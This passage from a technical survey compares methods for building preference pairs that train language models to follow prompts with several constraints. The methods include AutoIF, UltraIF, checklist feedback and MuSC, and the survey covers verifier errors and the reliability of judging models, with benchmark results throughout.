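All those tests use the constraint types that appeared in training. FollowBench and CELLO, a benchmark of realistic instructions in Chinese, consist almost entirely of constraint types that did not. On these two benchmarks, DPO sometimes did worse than SFT with the corrected answers as targets.

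In FollowBench's mixed category, where each prompt combines constraints of different kinds, LLaMA2-13B's score rose from 25.9% to 38.8% with SFT and to 36.5% with DPO. The category has 85 prompts, so SFT's lead over DPO is two prompts. The score over the whole benchmark barely changed, from 42.0% before training to 42.4% after SFT and 42.8% after DPO. The gains on mixed prompts came with losses elsewhere, especially on style, where accuracy fell from 84.0% to 74.0% with SFT and to 77.3% with DPO.

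The gap is much bigger on CELLO, where the score rose from 40.2 to 56.1 with SFT but only to 44.2 with DPO. He et al. suggest that DPO generalises less well to prompts unlike those in its pairs. That may be right, but DPO's learning rate was also about 17 times that of SFT, which could have made the model overfit its training data more.

Neither method reduced general ability much. The average score on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning was 59.9 before training, 59.1 after SFT and 59.9 after DPO. The training mix included 10,000 ordinary chat conversations to prevent such losses.

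### One constraint per training prompt, or several

Before building the pairs, He and colleagues checked whether training prompts should contain several constraints at all, since a model that learns each constraint separately might be able to combine them without further help. They divided the prompts of IFEval and FollowBench into training and test parts. From the training part they made two sets of equal size, one mostly with single constraints and the other mostly with more than three. They then used plain SFT to train only on GPT-3.5-turbo answers that met every constraint.

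Vicuna-7B had a whole-prompt accuracy of 34.2% on FollowBench before training. Training on single-constraint prompts lowered this to 33.6%, while training on multi-constraint prompts raised it to 36.4%. LLaMA2-13B started at 32.6% and fell to 30.2% with single-constraint prompts, but rose to 33.6% with multi-constraint prompts. The differences were smaller on IFEval, where LLaMA2-13B did slightly better with single-constraint prompts (26.3%) than with multi-constraint prompts (26.1%).

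Oddly, training on multi-constraint prompts helped most on tests with fewer constraints. Vicuna's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 55.9% with two constraints and from 37.3% to 47.5% with three, but fell from 30.9% to 22.3% with four. He et al. point out that the test set contained the prompts that GPT-3.5-turbo had failed, so its four- and five-constraint prompts were especially hard. This explains the low scores, but not why they fell below the untrained model's.

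This is weak evidence on its own, but Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also found, using a different method, that training on prompts with many constraints helps on prompts with fewer. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores answers the model generates during training and the score is the reward. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though the test prompts in IFEval and IFBench never have more than three.

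### Adding soft constraints one at a time

He and colleagues' method relies on a program to identify each failure, so it cannot handle soft constraints such as a friendly tone. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Mastery*, extended teacher-made pairs to soft constraints by replacing the program with a judging model. Unlike He and colleagues, they had GPT-4o write both answers in every pair, so none came from the student.

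They took 1,500 seed prompts from the same three sources and added five constraints to each, one at a time. GPT-4o wrote the soft constraints, which concerned content, situation (such as playing a role) or style, and the hard ones came from a fixed list. After each addition, GPT-4o answered the extended prompt, then judged the new answer against the winner of the previous round. The better answer became the chosen one and went on to the next round, and the other became the rejected one.

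Suppose the water prompt already has its word limit, bullet points and forbidden word, and the fourth round adds the friendly tone. GPT-4o writes a new notice, and the judge compares it with one written before tone was a requirement. The judge should usually prefer the new notice, but it may prefer the old one if the new one is friendly but breaks an earlier constraint by having four bullet points. In an example from the paper, the prompt required a description of quantum physics that included the term "wave function". When the next constraint required simple language, the new answer left out the term, and the judge chose the older answer.

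The judge made only a small difference to the order of the answers. Human experts ranked the answers to 100 seed prompts, and the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.862 with theirs, where 1 means the same order. Assuming that the newest answer is always best gave 0.847. The judge's few corrections still seem to matter on prompts with four or five constraints. On those prompts in FollowBench, Llama-3-8B averaged 44.8% after SFT on answers the judge had selected, compared with 38.4% after SFT without the judge.

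The process produced 17,043 pairs, spread fairly evenly over one to five constraints. Ren and colleagues used them in an easy-to-hard curriculum, training the student first on the 10,595 pairs with one to three constraints and then on the 6,448 with four or five, using DPO with an SFT term. The table gives whole-prompt accuracy, with strict scoring for IFEval.

| Student | Test | Before | SFT on the judge's winners | DPO with curriculum |
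|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | FollowBench | 51.7% | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | IFEval | 67.5% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | FollowBench | 46.8% | 45.3% | 48.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | IFEval | 47.0% | 56.8% | 53.4% |

DPO beat SFT in three of the four comparisons but lost by 3.4 points on IFEval with Mistral. The gains were modest on the soft constraints that the method was designed for. Whole-prompt accuracy on FollowBench's soft-constraint subset rose by about 2 points for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-32B and an older version of Mistral-7B. On CFBench, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 30% to 33%. GPT-4 graded both tests, and a closely related model had written and selected the training answers, so some of the improvement may reflect stylistic biases that the GPT models share.

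Adding the curriculum raised Llama-3-8B's FollowBench score by 1.5 points, from the 53.1% it reached with DPO on the same pairs, but made almost no difference on IFEval. After the easy stage, the model did better than before training on prompts with one to three constraints and worse on those with four or five, a loss that the hard stage reversed.

Ren and colleagues also tried replacing every training prompt and its chosen answer with the prompt and answer that include all the constraints. This scored 53.5%, against 54.6% for the gradual version. The gradual version scored 6.5 points higher with four constraints but 3.0 points lower with five. A mixture of short and long prompts therefore did slightly better overall than long prompts alone, which qualifies the earlier finding in favour of multi-constraint prompts.

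Later methods kept parts of this design. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) also adds constraints one at a time, but it derives its training labels from the instructions themselves and uses reinforcement learning. *STAIF* (2026) uses preference training only for soft constraints and then RLVR for hard ones, on the grounds that preference methods give too weak a learning signal for hard constraints. However, Ren and colleagues' pairs raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy more on IFEval's hard constraints (5 points) than on FollowBench's soft ones (about 2 points).

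## Pairs made by sampling many answers and checking each constraint

Sampling avoids editing, which can break parts of an answer that were already right. The student model generates several answers to one prompt, a verifier checks each answer against every constraint, and the developer pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. Researchers call this rejection sampling because it discards most of the answers.

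Suppose five notices for the water prompt meet 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2 of its constraints. The usual pair uses the notice that meets 5 as the chosen answer and the one that meets 2 as the rejected answer. Huang and colleagues sampled five answers for each turn of a conversation, with Llama-3.1 8B as the student and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. GPT-4o-mini had to repeat each constraint, explain whether the answer met it, and then give a verdict.

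Sampling may produce few answers that meet every constraint. Before training, Llama-3.1 8B met about 72% of the constraints in SysBench. At that rate, if constraints are independent, an answer meets all five constraints of a prompt 19% of the time, and five samples include at least one perfect answer for 66% of prompts. With ten constraints per prompt, five samples include a perfect answer for only 17% of prompts. The real figures are probably lower, since several answers to the same prompt tend to miss the same constraint. Developers can draw more samples, refine failed answers by tree search, or use a stronger model to write the chosen answers. They can also accept a chosen answer that misses some constraints, as long as the rejected one misses more.

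### AutoIF: a model writes the checking programs

People wrote IFEval's checking programs, which cover only 25 types of constraint. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces AutoIF, a method in which a model writes both the constraints and the programs. It starts from a small handwritten set of constraints, such as answering only with words that begin with B. A teacher model (Qwen2-72B, LLaMA3-70B or GPT-4, depending on the run) writes new ones that a Python function could check. For each constraint, it then writes several checking functions and test cases, which are short sample answers labelled as passing or failing.

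Any of these functions and labels may be wrong, so AutoIF checks them against each other. It keeps a function only if it runs and matches the labels on more than half of the test cases, and it keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions match its label. The teacher also translates each function back into a plain-language constraint, and a small classifier compares it with the original. AutoIF drops the constraint if the two contradict each other, which happened in about 15% of cases.

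AutoIF attaches each surviving constraint to 16 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots, and samples eight answers per combination. Some combinations make no sense, such as a request for a news article with a two-word limit, so the teacher rates how well each answer serves the request, and AutoIF drops answers rated below 8 out of 10. In each pair, the chosen answer passes more than half of the functions for its constraint and the rejected answer passes none. Some pairs use the test cases as answers.

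With GPT-4 as the teacher, 210,000 candidates yielded 25,000 SFT examples and 15,000 preference pairs. With Qwen2-72B as the teacher, 123,000 candidates yielded 10,000 SFT examples and 4,000 pairs. The table shows Qwen2-7B's whole-prompt accuracy on IFEval under loose scoring.

| Training | Data from Qwen2-72B | Data from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| SFT | 44.5% | 52.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44.7% | 59.3% |
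| SFT, then DPO on the student's own fresh answers | 46.6% | 59.5% |

With GPT-4's data, training on the pairs added about 6 points to the SFT score. With Qwen2-72B's data, it added almost nothing unless the student model wrote the answers itself. The gain with GPT-4's data did not carry over to FollowBench, where per-constraint accuracy was 55.1% after SFT and 54.4% after DPO.

AutoIF adds only one constraint to each request, so it does not teach the student model to follow several at once. Dong and colleagues propose combining constraints as a next step.

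Turning off all the filters lowered the 46.6% in the table by 2.2 points, or about 12 prompts. The filters let some bad programs through. In one example from the paper, a function meant to check for a five-line verse rhyming AABBA compares only the last character of each line and looks for the pattern AAABB. The sample poem passes because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops.

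### UltraIF: questions written along with the constraints

*UltraIF* (An, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) also covers soft constraints by pairing each constraint with a yes-or-no question for a judging model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct first broke down real requests from ShareGPT. From "In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books", it would extract the plain request for ten Chinese books, the constraint about tone, and the question "Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone?"

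An 8-billion-parameter model, the composer, was trained on about 200,000 such examples to do the reverse. Given a plain request, it outputs the matching question and a version of the request with an added constraint. Running it again on its own output adds another constraint. Because the composer learned from real requests, its constraints should resemble what people ask for. One of its examples asks for an explanation of a blockchain term that a ten-year-old could understand.

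A second model then writes several answers to the new prompt, and the same model judges them. It answers all the questions in one call, giving an explanation and a yes or no for each. An and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for this in some runs and the 8B version in others. Their smaller datasets had 10,000 SFT examples and 8,000 preference pairs, and the largest had 175,000 examples and 20,000 pairs.

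During pair construction, 60% of UltraIF's candidates passed its checks, compared with 26% for AutoIF. An and colleagues count this as a saving, but a judge that accepts bad answers would also produce a high pass rate. The checks did improve the SFT data, since removing them lowered scores by 3.4 to 5.4 points, with larger losses when prompts had more added constraints.

An and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. After SFT on data from the 70B model, its strict whole-prompt accuracy on IFEval was 54.0%. Three rounds of DPO, with more constraints in each round, brought it to 55.5%, 55.1% and 56.8%. In the third round, the chosen answers became less likely than under the reference model, which is the displacement problem described earlier. Replacing DPO in that round with a loss that also counteracts this drop raised accuracy to 58.2%. In a larger run with the 8B model as writer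 and judge, accuracy reached 69.9% after SFT and 71.4% after DPO, slightly above the 69.1% of Meta's own instruction-trained version.

### Checklist feedback: a separate score for each item

AutoIF and UltraIF both generate new constraints. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead created a checklist for each of 130,000 unmodified prompts from real conversations. They call the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, although they train with DPO.

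Four small models of different sizes answer the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads their answers and writes a checklist of ways an answer could fail, giving each item a weight from 0 to 100. Training on checklists made from the prompt alone lowered strict IFEval accuracy from 72.5% to 69.5%, while training on checklists made with sample answers left it almost unchanged at 72.6%. Every checklist also has a fixed item that requires the answer to address the request directly. Viswanathan and colleagues added it after early models learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

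The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two answers per prompt. The 72B model scores each answer 25 times on each checklist item, from 0 to 100, and the method averages the scores. If an item can be checked exactly, the 72B model also writes a program to check it, and the program's result, counted as 0 or 100, is averaged with the average score. The answer with the higher weighted total becomes the chosen answer. Training uses only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item, or about 52,000 pairs. Grading took about four days on eight H100 processors, and training took three hours. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but gave less consistent gains on FollowBench.

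Viswanathan and colleagues also trained on pairs labelled in other ways. In one of these, the same judge gave a single overall score instead of using a checklist. The InFoBench column in the table shows per-constraint accuracy on that test's 500 prompts, and the other two columns show whole-prompt accuracy.

| Source of the labels | IFEval (strict) | FollowBench | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.5% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
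| Skywork, a leading reward model | 68.0% | 69.5% | 82.0% |
| Judge, one overall score | 68.9% | 70.3% | 76.1% |
| Judge and programs, checklist | 72.6% | 75.3% | 84.1% |

The comparison with the single overall score is the most informative, because it uses the same judge and also averages 25 scores. Training on pairs chosen without the checklist made the student worse on all three tests. One likely reason is that the overall score often failed to reflect large differences between answers. For a translation into Spanish, the judge gave an overall score of 100 both to a correct answer and to a jumble of several languages. When it scored the checklist items instead, it gave the correct answer 95 and the jumble 0.

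The programs were less dependable in that example, scoring both answers 100. Unlike AutoIF, the method does not run the programs on test cases. On FollowBench, the student scored 73.6% with programs alone, 73.8% with the judge alone and 75.3% with both. It did better on format constraints without the programs (68.7%) than with them (64.0%), although programs should check format better than other constraints. Faulty programs or chance could explain this.

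### The methods on the same amount of data

Li and colleagues reran AutoIF, UltraIF and plain rejection sampling with 12,000 training examples each, along with the corrected answers of He and colleagues. The table gives whole-prompt accuracy for two student models that were already instruction-tuned. IFEval here means the 108 prompts that Li and colleagues held out, so each prompt changes the score by almost one percentage point.

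| Pairs | Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench | Llama-3.1-8B: IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.5% | 50.9% | 80.6% | 22.5% | 51.5% |
| Corrected answers | 74.1% | 27.6% | 51.6% | 76.9% | 33.7% | 50.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 75.7% | 24.8% | 46.2% | 81.5% | 23.8% | 46.8% |
| AutoIF | 74.1% | 31.3% | 52.5% | 84.3% | 35.7% | 49.3% |
| UltraIF | 67.1% | 24.4% | 45.1% | 83.8% | 26.0% | 47.8% |

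AutoIF did best on IFBench with both students, probably because its invented constraints gave them more variety. None of the methods helped much on FollowBench, which has most of the soft constraints. UltraIF lowered the score there for both students, even though it was designed for such constraints. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UltraIF, because the student wrote both answers in its pairs, while the much stronger DeepSeek v3.1 wrote the chosen answers in plain rejection sampling. UltraIF's gain of about 3 points with Llama on IFEval fits An and colleagues' own result for that model, a rise of 2.4 to 5.9 points.

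The FollowBench scores in this table can't be compared with those of Viswanathan and colleagues, who measured 71.4% for the same untrained Qwen model. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and changing the judge can move scores by many points.

### False passes and false failures

All these methods depend on the verifier. Li and colleagues compared three ways of checking constraints, using one model's answers to the 108 IFEval prompts. According to IFEval's official programs, 81 of the 108 answers met every constraint. Li and colleagues then built training pairs with each way of checking and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them.

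| Verifier | Correct verdicts (of 108) | Good answers failed (of 81) | Bad answers passed (of 27) | Whole-prompt accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program per constraint | 93 | 15 | 0 | 85.4% |
| One program for the whole prompt | 74 | 34 | 0 | 84.0% |
| Judging model | 75 | 29 | 4 | 80.8% |

DeepSeek v3.1 wrote the programs for single constraints. Each had to get at least five of six test cases right, or DeepSeek wrote a new one. That is stricter than AutoIF's requirement of more than half.

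Even so, these programs marked 15 good answers as failures. Each additional check is another chance to reject a good answer, so such errors would probably be more common on prompts with more constraints than IFEval's.

A checker that wrongly passes an answer can put a bad answer in the chosen position. Suppose a prompt bans the word "inconvenience", but the program searches only for the lower-case form. A notice with the heading "Inconvenience on Tuesday" passes and becomes the chosen answer. If the rejected notice avoids the word but has four bullet points, DPO makes the forbidden word more likely. An SFT term makes this worse by directly raising the bad notice's probability. The program makes the same mistake on every prompt with such a ban, so the errors do not cancel out.

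A false failure, where the checker fails an answer that meets the constraint, can put a good answer in the rejected position. Suppose a program recognises only hyphens as bullet points and fails a good notice that uses asterisks. If that notice is rejected in favour of another good one, the pair teaches nothing about the constraints, and training makes a good notice less likely. The student may also come to favour hyphens, which does little harm. False failures also waste answers, and if every good answer to a difficult prompt fails, the prompt is dropped and the training set becomes easier. Sampling more answers can partly make up for this.

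Li and colleagues' results suggest that false passes do more harm than false failures. Of the 61 answers that the program for the whole prompt failed, and that could therefore be used as rejected answers, 34 were good. Training on its pairs still worked almost as well as training on pairs from the more accurate programs. The judging model was right about as often as that program, but it passed four bad answers, and the model trained on its pairs scored 3.2 points lower. This evidence is weak, because 3.2 points is only three or four of the 108 prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier work that also found false passes more harmful in reinforcement learning.

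If false passes are indeed worse, AutoIF's rule for pairs should be stricter about chosen answers than rejected ones. Instead, it requires a rejected answer to fail every function but lets a chosen answer fail almost half of them. Dong and colleagues varied the share of functions an answer had to pass to be included in the SFT data, and 80% gave the best results. Requiring answers to pass all of them was worse, probably because it left too little data.

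### How reliable judging models are

Recent tests of judging models give very different impressions, largely because some use much easier cases than others.

*SEQUOR* (2026) tested four judges on 500 constraints, each with one answer written to meet it and one written to break it, and concluded that models judge reliably. But deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than the near misses that sampling produces. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used a sample of 250 model answers and found that GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human experts on semantic, business and legal constraints was 0.82, compared with 0.94 between the experts.

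In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 constraints as met, partly met or missed in answers from a small model. People marked 85.0% as met, so marking every constraint as met would be right that often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 85.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 82.8% and GPT-5.2 on 80.9%, all with reasoning switched on. The judges were still useful because they found many of the failures that marking everything as met would miss. On a measure that gives the three labels equal weight, they scored between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with 0.31 for marking everything as met. They did worst on partly met constraints, which they often marked as met, an error that produces false passes in training data.

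Lee and colleagues also asked each judge the same question five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave inconsistent verdicts on 5% of the constraints, GPT-5.2 on 15% and Llama 3.2 3B on 35%. Averaging many scores, as in checklist feedback, reduces this kind of error, but it does not help when a judge is consistently too lenient.

The hardest cases come from *RubricEval* (2026). Pan, Lin and colleagues began with about 20,700 requirements from existing tests, had four models judge whether real answers met them, and discarded the cases on which all four agreed. Of the 3,486 cases they kept, 2,034 were easy, meaning the four models agreed after looking at each requirement separately. The other 1,452 were hard, and two reasoning models settled them. The table shows the average of each judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on missed ones, so guessing scores 50%.

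| Judge | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |

Judges do better than these figures on ordinary answers, where most verdicts are uncontroversial. The labels are also imperfect, since people agreed with only 85% of those sampled. Small judges had trouble even with the easy cases. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.2%, which suggests that small models may label pairs unreliably.

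Four judges were right 79% to 87% of the time on tone and style, but only 71% to 82% of the time on keeping to a role or persona. Hard constraints were sometimes more difficult to judge than soft ones. GPT-4o was right 68.7% of the time on limits to quantity, compared with 79.0% on tone, so it is better to check hard constraints with programs.

How the judge is prompted matters as much as which judge is used. When GPT-4.1 judged a whole list of requirements at once without explanations, it scored 63.4%. Adding explanations raised this to 70.4%, and judging one requirement at a time with explanations raised it to 82.2%. UltraIF's judge explains each verdict but answers all the questions in one call. Asking them separately might have produced cleaner pairs, but would have required more calls.

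Even if the judge's error rate on each constraint is modest, many chosen answers can miss at least one constraint. Suppose a student meets each of five constraints 72% of the time, and the judge is right 90% of the time, whether or not a constraint is met. If all errors are independent, 19% of the answers that pass every check still miss at least one constraint. With a more lenient judge, which passes 95% of met constraints but also 30% of missed ones, the share rises to 44%.

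Checking whether judges agree helps filter out wrong verdicts. On a set of verdicts that people had labelled, Pan and colleagues' four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but a majority vote on disputed cases was right only 69.5% of the time. Sampling usually produces more answers than training needs, so developers can discard the disputed ones, although the student then sees fewer borderline cases.

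## Pairs made by removing or altering a constraint

Correction and sampling both depend on the student failing by itself. A developer can instead provoke the failure by changing the prompt slightly, having a model answer both versions, and using the answer to the changed prompt as the rejected answer to the original. If the developer removes the ban on the word "inconvenience" from the water prompt, a model will often apologise for the inconvenience. The resulting notice is a good answer to the shorter prompt but violates the full one. In principle, nobody has to look for the fault, because the developer knows which constraint was removed.

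### Word limits that reverse a preference

The simplest version reuses existing answers and changes only the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds a word limit to each prompt in a set of ordinary preference pairs ranked by people (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025; first released June 2024).

Each original preference pair yields two new pairs with different word limits. In the first, the limit is ten words above the length of the longer answer, so both answers meet it and the original preference stands. In the second, the limit is a random number between the two lengths, so only the shorter answer meets it and becomes the chosen one. For example, if people preferred a 120-word notice about the water to a 70-word one, the 120-word notice remains the chosen answer under a 130-word limit, but the 70-word notice is chosen under a limit of, say, 90 words.

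| Limit added to the prompt | Answers that meet it | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 120 words | 70 words |
| 130 words | both | 120 words | 70 words |
| 80 words | only the shorter one | 70 words | 120 words |

The last two rows contain the same answers in opposite order, which rules out a shortcut. With only the first row, the student can lower the loss by making the long notice more likely whatever the prompt. If it did that here, it would have the same margin *m* in favour of the long notice under both limits, and the two losses would add up to

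$$-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)$$

This sum is smallest at *m* = 0, where it is 1.39, and rises to 3.75 at *m* = 3.7. The student can therefore get below 1.39 only by treating the two limits differently. It also gains nothing by favouring accidental features of an answer. If the long notice opens with "Hi neighbours", that greeting appears once in the winning answer and once in the losing one.

The original pairs were 3,200 pairs of human-written answers from Open Assistant. Yuan and colleagues set aside 223 pairs whose answers differed in length by less than ten words, and made 5,954 new pairs from the remaining 2,977. The longer answer had won in 1,894 of those 2,977 original pairs, so that many preferences should have flipped. The paper reports 1,083, but that is the number of original pairs in which the shorter answer had won, and those preferences cannot flip.

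For the test, Yuan and colleagues added word limits to 802 prompts from AlpacaEval. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that three strong models of the time gave to the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time. The table shows how often the trained models exceeded it.

| Student | Before training | DPO on ordinary pairs | DPO with length-limit pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
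| Llama-2-70B, base | 62.6% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama-2-70B, chat | 28.2% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 71.6% | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 7.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

The Llama-2 base model's win rate against the shortest of the three strong answers also rose, from 4.6% with ordinary pairs to 13.6% with the new ones. But any answer over the length limit lost automatically. Among answers within the limit, the win rate was about 13.5% with ordinary pairs and 14.6% with the new ones, so the rise came mostly from the model learning to stay within the limit rather than to write better.

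SFT on the preferred answers, with the limits in the prompts, did not teach the models to stay within the limits. After SFT, the Llama-2 base model exceeded 46.7% of the limits and the chat model exceeded 50.5%, which is worse than the chat model did before SFT. This is probably because a 70-word answer fits a limit of 80 words and a limit of 300 equally well, so a model can learn little from the answer alone about what the number means.

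Adding a general length penalty to DPO did not teach the base model to follow length limits either, and it still exceeded 45.0% of them. The penalty also shortened its responses to prompts with no limit, from an average of 211 words to 187, while the model trained on length-limit pairs averaged 220. However, training on those pairs did shorten the base Llama-3-8B model's responses to such prompts, from 188 words to 158.

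All the training limits counted words and used one fixed wording, but some of the skill carried over to IFEval. The Llama-3 base model's violation rate fell from 48.5% with ordinary pairs to 22.7% on the 22 prompts with a maximum number of sentences, and from 63.6% to 16.7% on the 22 with a maximum number of words. The same recipe with minimum lengths reduced the instruct model's violation rate on minimum-length limits from 19.8% to 3.2%.

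Most of the training limits were between 50 and 300 words, and models in general still struggled with much longer targets. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that models asked for very long texts, such as a 10,000-word novel, often stopped far too early or refused. *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (2025) addresses the same problem by training a reward model to separate people's content preferences from the length a prompt requires.

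### MuSC: leaving out some of the constraints

Word limits are unusually convenient, because anyone can tell from two existing answers which limits would separate them. For a persona or a tone, the developer needs new answers. MuSC, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MuSC*, developed, gets them by removing constraints. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who devised reverse preference optimisation.)

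The student generates the pairs itself. It first splits a prompt into separate constraints. A script then drops 30% of them at random, but never the first, which usually sets the task. The student writes one new prompt from the full list and another from the shortened list, then answers both. The answer to the full prompt is the chosen response, and the answer to the shortened prompt is the rejected one. Since the student rewrites both prompts in the same way, they should differ mainly in the missing constraints. Huang and colleagues used only prompts with three to ten constraints and discarded pairs whose answers were identical.

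No verifier checks whether the chosen answer meets the dropped constraint or whether the rejected answer misses it. Suppose the student meets a constraint 70% of the time when the prompt includes it and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the two answers are independent, the chosen answer will be better on that constraint in 49% of pairs and worse in 9%, and the two will tie in the other 42%. For a friendly tone, which most models adopt anyway, the rates might be 95% and 90%. The chosen answer would then be better in only 9.5% of pairs and worse in 4.5%. Dropping a constraint therefore works best when the student would rarely meet it unprompted.

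One of the paper's examples has a faulty chosen answer. The prompt asks for a sentence about flying pigs in correct C#. The chosen answer is a short program, but as printed it lacks a closing quotation mark and would not run. The rejected answer is an ordinary exclamation, apparently because its prompt left out the C# requirement.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, use a similar method for planning tasks such as travel itineraries. They get the rejected plan by removing all the constraints from the prompt. They keep a pair only if the chosen plan passes the task's check, which removes one of the errors above, but they do not require the rejected plan to fail the check.

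Despite the noise, MuSC outperformed the other methods Huang and colleagues tried. They used either 2,000 prompts from WizardLM, a public collection of complicated instructions, or prompts that the student generated from ten examples. The table gives whole-prompt accuracy on CFBench, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B, own prompts | Llama-3-8B, existing prompts | Qwen2-7B, own prompts | Qwen2-7B, existing prompts |
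|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24% | 24% | 36% | 36% |
| Student corrects its own answers | 20% | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| Student scores its sampled answers | 26% | 27% | 38% | 37% |
| GPT-4 scores the sampled answers | 25% | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| MuSC | 32% | 30% | 42% | 44% |

On Llama's own prompts, per-constraint accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, and whole-prompt accuracy on FollowBench from 62.4% to 66.7%. MuSC also raised whole-prompt accuracy on CFBench by 7 and 8 points for two versions of Llama-3-8B that had received SFT but no preference training.

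The GPT-4 row is surprising because a much stronger judge did no better than the student itself. Huang and colleagues argue that answers sampled from one model for one prompt are usually too similar to make a useful pair, whoever judges them. Their results fit this explanation, but a weakness in the scoring could also explain them, like that of the single overall score in the checklist experiments.

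Removing constraints from a prompt worked better than replacing them with opposite or unrelated ones. With existing prompts, removal gave Llama a whole-prompt accuracy of 34%, compared with 28% for either kind of replacement. (The paper's main results give 30% for what looks like the same setup as the 34%, so differences of a few points may be noise.) Qwen scored 43% with removal, 39% with unrelated constraints and 37% with opposites. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower scores from replacement to answers that end up too far from the original. As the share of constraints removed rose from 10% to 50%, scores on CFBench first rose and then fell slightly, while quality on ordinary chat prompts declined considerably at the higher shares.

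### Token weights from two versions of the prompt

Having two prompts for every pair also gives MuSC a way to avoid treating all tokens alike. The student reads an answer twice, once after the full prompt and once after the shortened one. At each position *t*, MuSC calculates the entropy of the student's next-token distribution, which measures how undecided the student is:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

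The sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. If one token has nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to 0. Writing *H<sub>t</sub>*<sup>full</sup> and *H<sub>t</sub>*<sup>short</sup> for the values under the two prompts, the weight of a token is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}\min\big(2,\;H_t^{\text{full}}/H_t^{\text{short}}\big)&\text{in the chosen answer}\\[4pt]\min\big(2,\;H_t^{\text{short}}/H_t^{\text{full}}\big)&\text{in the rejected answer}\end{cases}$$

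To compute the DPO margin, the method multiplies each token's change in log-probability by its weight and adds up the results. The cap of 2 stops a few extreme ratios from dominating. Huang and colleagues also add a small SFT term to the loss.

The water prompt gives an example of these weights working as intended. Suppose the shortened prompt lacks the rule about three bullet points, and the rejected notice has just finished its third bullet point. Under the full prompt, the student puts almost all its probability on ending the list, with an entropy of 0.2. Under the shortened prompt, its probability is more spread out, with an entropy of 0.8. The ratio of the two entropies is 4, but the weight is capped at 2, so training pushes down the probability of starting a fourth bullet point twice as hard as usual.

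Suppose the shortened prompt lacks the ban on "inconvenience", and the rejected notice has reached the words "We apologise for the". Under the shortened prompt, "inconvenience" is almost certain to follow, and the entropy is 0.3. Under the full prompt, the student's probability is spread across "disruption", "trouble" and other words, and the entropy is 1.5. The weight is 0.2, so the word that breaks the rule gets a fifth of the normal push. Entropy depends on how the student spreads its probability, not on which word the notice contains. The weights therefore suit constraints that narrow the student's options at the critical position, but can be counterproductive for constraints that rule out the obvious choice.

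Huang and colleagues tested their pairs with and without token weights in SimPO and IPO, two alternatives to DPO. The pairs alone raised Llama's whole-prompt accuracy on CFBench by 6 to 9 points, and adding the weights raised it by a modest 0 to 4 more. Comparing the two prompts does seem important when the weights are based on entropy. In DPO, weights based on entropy under a single prompt gave 28%, compared with 34% for the ratio. Average scores on tests of knowledge, maths and programming changed by about one point at most, with or without weights.

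*Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) compares token probabilities with and without each constraint instead of using preference pairs. It starts from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a teacher. For each answer, the teacher calculates the probability of every token under the full prompt, then again with each constraint removed in turn. If the teacher gives the banned word "inconvenience" a probability of 80% without the ban and 1% with it, the log-probability drops by 4.4, and the student gets a strong negative signal at that word. For each token, the method sums these differences over all the constraints, limits the total to between −5 and 5, doubles it and adds it to the ordinary distillation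 reward.

With plain distillation, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student averaged 47.6% whole-prompt accuracy over seven benchmarks, and the added signal raised this to 51.4%. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, the average rose from 61.9% to 64.3%. The added signal requires one extra pass of the teacher over each answer for every constraint in the prompt.

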